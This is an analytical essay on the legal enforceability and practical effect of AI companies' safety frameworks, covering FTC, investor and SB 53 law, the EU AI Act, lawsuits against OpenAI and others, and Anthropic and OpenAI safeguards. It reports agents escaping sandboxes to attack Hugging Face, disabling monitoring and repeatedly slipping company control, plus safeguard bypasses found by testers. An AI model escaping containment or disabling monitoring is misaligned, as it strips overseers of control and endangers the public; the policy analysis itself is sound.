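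No public enforcement action seems to have followed. The FTC doesn't have to act on such complaints, so a deception law that depends on it for enforcement is weak when the agency has little interest in using it. The FTC was already investigating OpenAI. In 2023 it had demanded all of the company's public statements about its products' capabilities and risks, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. In July 2025 the Trump administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review investigations from the previous administration and make sure they didn't unduly burden AI innovation.

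The FTC also can't usually fine a company for a first deceptive statement. Instead, it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company violates it. Facebook agreed to such an order in 2012 after the FTC accused it of breaking its privacy promises, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order.

A company that publicly says it is keeping an earlier promise can create a new basis for a legal claim against it. Miller (2024) reports in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?* that six of the seven companies that first signed the 2023 White House pledge described how they were carrying it out. The pledge had no legal force, but a statement such as "we test our models before release" is a claim about present fact that can be false. However, the companies made their statements to a specialist news service, and a court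 might doubt that many consumers relied on them.

States have been more active than the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June 2026 under its law on deceptive and unfair practices. University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) notes that the complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's page on parental controls. EPIC reports that Florida wants the court to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT as safe. The Florida Attorney General also seeks to hold Altman personally liable. The case concerns harm to users, especially children, so it avoids the difficulty about materiality.

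### Misleading investors

Investors can sue over a false statement that a reasonable investor would consider important. Under Rule 10b-5, the main anti-fraud rule, they must also show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, that they relied on it, and that it caused their loss. If the registration statement (the document a company files before selling shares to the public) was materially false or misleading, people who bought shares in the offering generally don't have to prove that the company knew.

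Courts throw out many of these cases because the statement was too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on, which lawyers call puffery. In 2019 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit against the insurer Cigna, whose code of ethics had stressed integrity and compliance with the law, calling such statements "a textbook example of 'puffery'". By contrast, a judge let a suit go ahead against the coal company Massey Energy, which had published injury rates to show how safe its mines were. After an explosion at one of the mines killed 29 people in 2010, investors alleged that the figures were false. The company's new owner settled the case for $265 million.

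By this standard, an AI company risks very little by saying that it takes safety seriously, but investors may have a claim if it falsely says that, before releasing a model, it tested whether the model could help with biological weapons. They would still need to have lost money, and a broken safety promise might not lower the share price. Investors could even welcome a faster release. A claim is more likely after an accident, when the share price has fallen and lawyers review what the company said about its precautions.

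Anthropic submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. According to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026), the company warns investors in the risk factors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In November, Anthropic amended the statement to add that the insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. Risk factors protect a company because investors who have read a warning will find it hard to complain when the risk comes true.

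The same law gives Anthropic a reason to be modest about its promises. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the filing plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic commits to embedded evaluators but treats most of Amodei's plan for slowing AI development as something the whole industry would have to do together, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve itself. A month later Anthropic unilaterally paused the general release of new advanced models, so investors would have little basis for claiming that the filing exaggerated the company's caution.

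Since 1995, Congress has protected many corporate forecasts from lawsuits, but not those made in initial public offerings. Anthropic's lawyers therefore had good reason to keep firm promises about future safety measures out of its IPO filing. What Anthropic told investors may be a better guide than its essays to which commitments it is confident of keeping. The filings are also a source of information, such as Anthropic's disclosure in November that it had reached its AI research threshold.

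### SB 53's duty to follow the framework

California's law avoids most of the difficulties of a deception claim. The attorney general only has to show that the company failed to do something it promised in its framework, not that a consumer might have been misled or an investor lost money.

SB 53 also bans a company from making materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its framework, catastrophic risks from its models, or how it manages those risks. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that breaks its framework can't use good faith as a defense.

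A violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious it is, and only the attorney general can sue. Companies required to publish a framework have yearly revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue. In the signalling example, the regulator could learn something from a pledge only if the penalty was large enough to deter a careless company, and $1 million is unlikely to be enough. Several violations would cost more, and the publicity could cost more still.

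The amendment rules weaken the duty further. A company has to review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text with its reasons, but it doesn't need approval, and the law sets no standard for the reasons. The law also appears to let a company act on a change before publishing it. A company could drop a safeguard, release a model the same week and tell the public a month later, although lying about the old version would still be illegal.

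The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect in January 2026. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework required special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI treated the model as high-risk but apparently released it without those safeguards. OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It said the safeguards were required only for a high-risk model that could also work by itself for long periods.

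A court would have to decide what the sentence meant, and the company would argue for the narrower meaning. In contract disputes, judges sometimes read an ambiguous clause against whoever drafted it. SB 53 doesn't require them to read frameworks that way. If they don't, a company can gain from unclear drafting both when readers assume the stronger promise and when a court enforces only the weaker one.

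A company can also choose which of its documents it is legally required to follow. Anthropic keeps a separate framework for its legal duties, so breaking a promise that appears only in its Responsible Scaling Policy probably wouldn't violate the duty to comply with that framework. A false statement about catastrophic risk in the policy could still be illegal.

### What signing the EU code changes

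The EU's code of practice is voluntary, and the Commission can't fine a company simply for breaking it. But whether or not they sign the code, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models and report serious incidents. A signatory that ignores its own framework loses its best evidence that it is meeting these requirements, and the Commission can then ask whether it has broken the Act.

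The Commission has been able to fine developers of these models since 2 August 2026. A company with a yearly turnover of €20 billion can be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU. It can separately fine a company for giving it incorrect or misleading information, so a framework that a signatory sends to the AI Office carries more legal risk than one it only posts on its website.

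The Commission said that during the first year it would treat signatories that hadn't yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. That period ended in August, and four months is too short to know how strict the Commission will be. The Act also requires the Commission to take a company's commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine, but doesn't specify how. A company could argue that having signed should reduce its fine, and the Commission could answer that the company knew exactly what it was supposed to do.

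Under another provision, if the Commission opens talks with a company about a serious risk and the company offers to fix it, the Commission can make that offer legally binding. Both sides know from the start that they are negotiating a legal duty, which wasn't true of the commitments companies signed at the White House.

In Europe, as in California, a company can rewrite its framework, but it must still comply with the AI Act. If it removed the only safeguard keeping a serious risk under control, publishing its reasons wouldn't be enough to comply.

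### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group over the July attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public", and the two verbs correspond roughly to two legal theories.

The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be fraudulent under this law if it is likely to deceive the public, even if the state can't name anyone who relied on it. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests "under strict control and with constant oversight". It also said repeatedly that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in sandboxes, closed environments secure enough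 to contain them. The state says that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later.

These statements mostly describe what OpenAI was already doing, so the state doesn't have to prove that the company never meant to keep a promise. OpenAI can argue that "robust" monitoring and "appropriate" safeguards are matters of opinion. But if the state can show that OpenAI claimed "constant oversight," or something close to it, that claim would be much harder to defend, because an attack lasted two and a half days without OpenAI noticing.

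The complaint opens with these general assurances but doesn't attribute them to the Preparedness Framework or a government pledge. It alleges that OpenAI broke its "own internal policies", which may be different from the ones it published. The title page doesn't cite SB 53, but the ban on unlawful practices lets the state sue over violations of other laws, so the state could still use SB 53. So far, the case is weak evidence that a frontier safety framework can be enforced, though it is better evidence that ordinary claims about testing can be.

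The second theory, public nuisance, does not require a promise. The state has to show that OpenAI interfered with rights shared by a community or a large number of people. California argues that anyone with a computer connected to the internet now bears a risk that OpenAI created. If that argument succeeds, a company that had never said anything about safety could be liable for the same conduct.

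California is seeking restitution, the surrender of profits and court orders to change how OpenAI works. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Courts can count every misleading communication as a separate violation, so the total can be large. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 a violation.

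OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Every major laboratory may have found that its models misbehave, but that doesn't answer the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI itself told people.

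OpenAI had also made promises directly to Bonta. When he cleared its restructuring in 2025, he signed a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a report by Politico. OpenAI needed his approval, so he could ask for commitments he was able to enforce. Few of the officials who have collected safety pledges from AI companies had that leverage.

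### Whether liability makes companies promise less

Suppose a company runs 1,000 dangerous tests a year and properly supervises 990 of them. If its framework promises to supervise every test, it has broken the framework ten times and could owe up to $10 million under SB 53 if each failure counts as a violation. A competitor that supervises only 600 but promises "appropriate oversight" may owe nothing, so lawyers at both companies will recommend the vaguer wording.

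Frank statements about risk can also be used against a company in court. On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same California law, asking for an injunction. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) builds much of its case from the defendants' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" and the passage about insurance in Anthropic's registration statement. It uses them to argue that the companies know their products are dangerous and can't control them. Unlike the attorney general, private plaintiffs under this law must show that they lost money or property, so the case may fail early. Even if it does, a company's lawyers will notice which statements the complaint used.

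Similarly, Boone reports that Bonta's complaint cites OpenAI's October disclosure that agents inside the company had been able to disable monitoring, and a research report finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. Other developers could conclude that they should publish less research of this kind. But the state also faults OpenAI for disclosing too little. OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times, and Xinhua notes that it had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents.

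Other fields give the worry some support. In 2024 Canada began requiring companies to have proper evidence for their environmental claims, and the Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers, promptly removed almost everything from its website, blaming uncertainty about the law. The accounting researchers Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk studied 827 shareholder lawsuits over companies' disclosures and found that the companies gave investors less information after being sued. Neither example shows how much of the lost information was worth having, and if the oil companies took down claims they couldn't support, the law was working.

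There is less evidence for AI. Anthropic turned several commitments into recommendations in February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, which is consistent with a chilling effect. But none of the main reasons it gave was about liability, and its staff were discussing a similar rewrite in January 2025, before SB 53 contained any duty to follow a framework. Companies have also made promises precise enough to check while SB 53 was in force. After its February changes, Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, and the signatories of the White House accord have accepted dates for hiring auditors.

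Losing some promises may be acceptable. If careless companies stop making promises they don't intend to keep, officials can put more trust in the promises that remain. Liability does damage when careful companies also make their promises vague, because officials can then no longer use the promises to tell careful companies from careless ones.

### Rules that don't reward vagueness

The most direct remedy is to specify what a framework must contain. SB 53 lists subjects that a framework has to cover, including thresholds, safeguards, security and the use of outside assessors, but mostly requires the company only to describe its approach to each. A stricter law could require a numerical or otherwise testable threshold, a named safeguard and a date, so that a framework promising only "appropriate oversight" would violate it. The proposed FRONTIER Act moves in this direction by letting a federal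 official set minimum requirements. However, such requirements can go out of date quickly, and companies may write only what is required.

Legislators can also require companies to control serious risks whatever they have promised, as the EU does. A company under that duty gains little from promising less. Its framework becomes evidence in its favour, and a detailed framework is better evidence than a vague one. But regulators then have to judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, which is much harder than checking whether it followed its own framework, and California has few people who could do it.

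Amendments need a separate rule. A law could make a company publish a change to its safety framework 30 days before acting on it instead of up to 30 days afterwards, with an exception for urgent security fixes. The company could still weaken the framework, but officials, customers and staff would have a month to object while the old promise was in force.

Protecting candour is harder, because a court can't easily punish a false reassurance without examining what the company knew. American aviation partly addresses this problem by letting pilots report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs. The aviation regulator generally doesn't punish an accidental violation if the pilot reported it within ten days, although accidents and crimes are excluded. A similar rule for AI could reduce the penalty when a company promptly reports losing control of an AI system, while leaving it fully liable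 for incidents it doesn't report.

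## What safety commitments do apart from influencing law

A company can sometimes face legal penalties for breaking a safety promise. But AI companies made some of their most expensive safety changes of 2025 at least partly because of their own frameworks, when no court or agency was forcing them to.

### Anthropic's safeguards for Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3, the stricter standard in its scaling policy. The standard applied to models that could significantly help people with a basic scientific education make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic hadn't established that Opus 4 could do this, but it explained at the time that the policy required stronger protections unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better than earlier models on some of the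 relevant tests, so Anthropic could no longer rule out that it had reached the threshold.

This rule probably mattered more than the threshold itself. Tests for dangerous capabilities often give unclear results, and without such a rule, a company could treat an unclear result as permission to release the model as usual.

To prevent misuse, Anthropic used separate AI models as real-time filters that blocked a narrow class of dangerous material, at first only material on biological weapons. To prevent theft of the model weights, it added more than 100 security controls. One requires a second person to approve any employee's access to the weights, and another limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

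Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the extra computation the filters require as "moderate" without giving a figure. In a research version Anthropic had described that January, the filters increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also block some legitimate questions, which inconveniences biologists. Anthropic had anticipated in its policy that security would need 5–10% of employees, and it reported 5.2%. Managers hiring to meet the target would probably produce a figure just inside the range, though this one may be a coincidence.

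Anthropic would probably have done some of this without a policy. It was already researching the filters, and it has commercial reasons to protect its models from theft. The policy's main contribution was probably to set a deadline, since the company had to have all the protections ready before it released a model it was unsure about. Holden Karnofsky thinks Anthropic wouldn't have managed this without the policy. He is an insider, but his view fits the sequence of events. After releasing its previous model in February, the company decided to prepare the protections for the next one whether or not it needed them.

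Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside Opus 4 but kept Sonnet 4 under the older standard because it had improved less on the weapons tests. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to look careful, it could have announced the new protections for both models. It followed its test results instead, which suggests that staff were using the policy to make decisions, although leaving the filters off the cheaper model also saved money.

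### OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent

Two months later OpenAI made a similar decision about ChatGPT agent, a product that can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model's biological capability is "High" if the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this, but treated it as High as a precaution. That rating meant OpenAI needed safeguards that reduced the risk enough for release.

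OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes two filters that cover all the product's traffic. A fast one picks out anything related to biology, and a slower one, which can reason about the content, decides whether the answer is safe to show. OpenAI tested the slower filter on deliberately difficult examples. It caught about 84% of the dangerous ones, and about 35% of the answers it flagged were harmless. OpenAI accepted that the system would sometimes block safe uses.

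Outside testing changed ChatGPT agent before its release. Britain's AI Security Institute found seven general methods of bypassing the safeguards, all of which also worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI fixed all seven weaknesses. Sixteen specialists with relevant doctorates made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal limits for biological risk. For each of those 16, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was acceptable.

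OpenAI's protection of the model against theft is harder to assess. The company described its security briefly and in general terms, and did not make clear whether it had met the standard its framework set for a High model. Outsiders can therefore be fairly confident that classifying the model as High led to better filters, but not that it led to better security.

OpenAI might have built the filters even without its framework. Anthropic had just done so, and a company whose product had helped someone make a biological weapon would face lawsuits and disgrace in any case. But the framework gave OpenAI a way to classify a vague worry and tied safeguards to that classification. The next month, OpenAI applied the same classification and safeguards to GPT-5. *Risky Business*, from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends the approach as a model for other developers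 and particularly praises OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence.

### Why 2026 is harder to read

The US government began to intervene directly in releases in 2026, which made it harder to attribute a company's caution to its framework. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited GPT-5.6 to selected partners at the government's request, to allow time for testing. OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July. The government had already restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their skill at cyberattacks.

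In December, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described a Senate bill that would require approval before each release as "in effect formalizing" what the administration was already doing.

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview in April, before these interventions, so that decision is better evidence of voluntary restraint. But Anthropic said its scaling policy hadn't required the decision, which makes it weaker evidence that frameworks affect what companies do. If Anthropic will hold back a model when no rule requires it, the company may also have needed its rules less in 2025 than the Opus 4 case suggests.

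### What independent graders found

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published the most recent grades in July in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence available by 3 June. To grade the frameworks, they considered how a company identifies risks, whether it turns its tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds, what safeguards it specifies and who is in charge. Microsoft wasn't among the nine.

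| Company | Safety framework | Testing for risks | Governance | Overall, out of 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ | B | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C− | C (2.01) |
| Meta | C− | D+ | D+ | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI | D | D− | F | F (0.65) |

The experts thought Anthropic's framework was the most detailed. They criticised OpenAI for letting its leadership overrule its internal safety group, and Google DeepMind for leaving it unclear who has the authority to decide. One called xAI's thresholds "effectively non-binding" because the company hadn't said who would act on them. Several objected that few thresholds at any company were numerical.

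These grades involve a good deal of judgement. The experts chose their own weights, and the Institute published only the averages. The Institute has views on policy, as do some of the reviewers, one of whom runs the advocacy group Encode. The overall grade takes account of whether a company endorsed a statement the Institute organised against building superintelligence. The grades for frameworks exclude that indicator, so they are more useful here.

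*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used a more detailed method and gave much lower marks. It scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best one on each criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have promised far more by copying their competitors. The median score for having a senior executive in charge of risk was zero. Microsoft got 25% on that criterion for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail.

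Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks are more useful to companies developing their own risk management than to outsiders trying to hold those companies to account. Many of the important clauses contain phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", which an official can't enforce. But an engineer can't work out what to do from these phrases either, so their vagueness is also a reason to doubt that a framework is much use inside the company.

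Both sets of graders mostly assessed what companies had written or disclosed, which may differ from what they do. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, offers a limited check because it directly compared the safeguards of four companies' models. Anthropic's and OpenAI's held, while Google's and xAI's failed. Anthropic and OpenAI also had the better framework grades, but with only four companies, this match would happen by chance one time in six. Even if it wasn't chance, companies that take safety seriously may write better frameworks and build better safeguards without either causing the other.

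### Recruits and the "Race to the Top"

If Dario Amodei is right about the "Race to the Top", a responsible company can raise its competitors' standards without help from the law, because recruits and customers reward good practices until rivals copy them. Amodei thinks this works best for the leading company, which gives a responsible company a reason to stay ahead, even though doing so also speeds up the whole field.

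Some outside evidence suggests that recruits care about safety. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, left in May 2024 complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks technology workers' careers, estimated in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way. But Anthropic was also growing very fast and its shares were rising in value, so safety may explain only a small part of that difference.

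Evidence that competitors respond by changing what they do is harder to find. Most of the later frameworks appeared around the Seoul deadline, so their spread is weaker support for Amodei's theory than it seems. *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, which Wildeford wrote at the Paris summit of February 2025, lists seven companies that were publishing or updating their safety documents at about that time. Job candidates are unlikely to have persuaded all seven in the same few weeks.

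OpenAI's biological safeguards are a better candidate for the Race to the Top, because they resembled Anthropic's and no government had set a deadline for them. Both companies acted before they were sure of the danger, filtered conversations in real time, paid outsiders to find weaknesses, and planned exceptions for trusted scientists. But they could have arrived at similar safeguards independently, because their models reached similar abilities at about the same time and both companies had written policies for that moment more than a year earlier.

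Public grading seems to put some pressure on companies, though more on some than on others. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, announced that five leading companies had answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. Five also answered for the July 2026 edition, including Meta, which rose from sixth place to fourth. xAI didn't answer and fell from fourth to seventh.

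Bad practice can spread in the same way. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause, and one reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". This judgment puts too much blame on Anthropic, since OpenAI had added its clause about rivals ten months before Anthropic's rewrite. But if companies copy the leader, as Amodei believes, they will also notice when the leader weakens its commitments.

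### Business customers and investors

A bank that buys access to an AI model worries about leaked data, wrong answers and outages. It has much less reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a weapon. In a 2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, business customers mostly chose models based on performance.

Some of the work that frameworks require matters to business customers. Anthropic listed several security certifications, including SOC 2 and ISO 27001, as part of its compliance with ASL-3, and large companies routinely ask suppliers for those certificates. Anthropic would have needed them to sell to businesses even if it had never published a scaling policy. Most customers gain nothing from filters for biological weapons, though, and a pharmaceutical company may find them irritating.

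Stelling and colleagues think that investors could use frameworks to judge how exposed a company is to AI risks. There is little sign that investors do this. Anthropic's shares rose after its November pause, which suggests that investors don't always punish caution, but they may have risen because the same news told investors how capable the next model was. Investors probably care more about whether a company can avoid a disaster than about the wording of its policy.

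### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

In early 2026 Anthropic lost the government's favour by keeping a commitment. Its contract with the Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that choose and attack targets without human involvement. The department wanted to be able to use the model for any lawful purpose.

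The Pentagon said it had no interest in illegal surveillance or in weapons without human involvement, but it objected to a private supplier deciding what the armed forces may do when the law and elected officials already set the limits. This objection is serious, since few people would want every arms manufacturer to have a veto over military operations. Amodei replied that AI models weren't reliable enough to control weapons by themselves. He also said surveillance law hadn't caught up with AI, because the government can legally buy scattered data and AI could assemble it into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

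After Anthropic refused to give way, President Trump ordered federal agencies on 27 February to stop using its products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a label designed for suppliers that a foreign adversary might exploit. Anthropic lost the contract and sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered the case.

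The dispute could have cost Anthropic far more than the contract. It told the court that the government's actions might reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars, partly because business customers were having doubts. Those customers feared losing their own government work, so in this case they pushed against a safety commitment.

The public and AI researchers reacted very differently. Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store within about a day, and hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting the same two limits. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February. After several days of criticism, it added more explicit wording against domestic surveillance, and Sam Altman admitted that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". This is probably the best evidence for the Race to the Top that doesn't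 rely on Amodei's word, because a competitor changed its contract under pressure from its users and staff.

Anthropic's refusal to agree to "any lawful purpose" in the dispute refutes the simplest version of the influence account, in which companies make commitments to please whoever is in power. A company with that aim would have found a way to agree. As in the signalling example, the refusal is real evidence about Anthropic because it had consequences that a careless company would have avoided.

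Anthropic may still have been building credibility with other people who affect the law. Members of Congress, judges and the next administration could see that the company had kept its word under pressure, and would have more reason to believe it afterwards. But Anthropic can hardly have counted on this, because when it refused, it knew that the government might punish it and could only guess whether anyone else would reward it. Its exclusion from official favour also didn't last, since Amodei signed the White House accord seven months later.

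The two limits were also narrow and left Anthropic free to do much military work. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute criticised its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to an American strike on a school in Iran. Amodei said he didn't know how the military had used Claude in that case, but that the use didn't cross Anthropic's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic had not promised to keep its AI out of lethal operations, and the dispute doesn't prove that it does so.

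### If officials never read the document

A safety framework can guide engineers, attract recruits and reassure officials at the same time. To judge whether it is mainly meant to reassure officials, we have to ask what would change if none of them ever read it.

Knowing whether a company would keep a safeguard if officials never read its framework doesn't always show what share of the framework's purpose is influence. Suppose a safeguard costs a company $10 million, and is worth $7 million to it through staff and customers and $5 million through officials. The company adopts the safeguard because its total value of $12 million exceeds its cost. The company would drop it if officials never read the framework, which makes influence look decisive, but would also drop it if staff and customers never read the framework. If the safeguard cost only $4 million, the company would keep it in both cases,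 and neither audience would seem to matter.

The nearest thing to an experiment is to look for burdensome commitments that a company kept when officials had little to offer in return. The safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent fit that description fairly well. Both were introduced in mid-2025, when the White House opposed new AI rules and had shown no sign of rewarding companies for filtering questions about biology. If the companies' frameworks had existed only to hold off federal regulation, that would have been a good time to conclude that neither model needed the safeguards. Both companies admitted they were unsure whether the safeguards were needed, so they could have reached that conclusion without obviously lying.

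But other officials were paying attention. The EU's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, and British and American government testers had examined that product's safeguards. A company might also expect a future administration to be stricter. The test therefore counts more against the view that companies use commitments to influence only federal policy than against the broader view that they use them to influence regulation.

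Companies do less well where outsiders cannot observe them. They often use a new model internally before releasing it, which can be dangerous if the model behaves badly or speeds up AI research. Only OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute how its external testing related to internal use, and it said that external testers did not finish until after "some period of broad internal use". The reviewers also found that no company had run controlled trials of whether its current flagship model helps people cause harm. OpenAI had run a small trial of this kind for ChatGPT agent the year before, comparing how well novices answered questions with and without it.

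A critic could reasonably conclude from companies' weaker internal precautions that they take most care over what outsiders will see. But those precautions don't show whether the companies are trying to impress officials or another audience, because customers, recruits and investors can't see inside the companies either.
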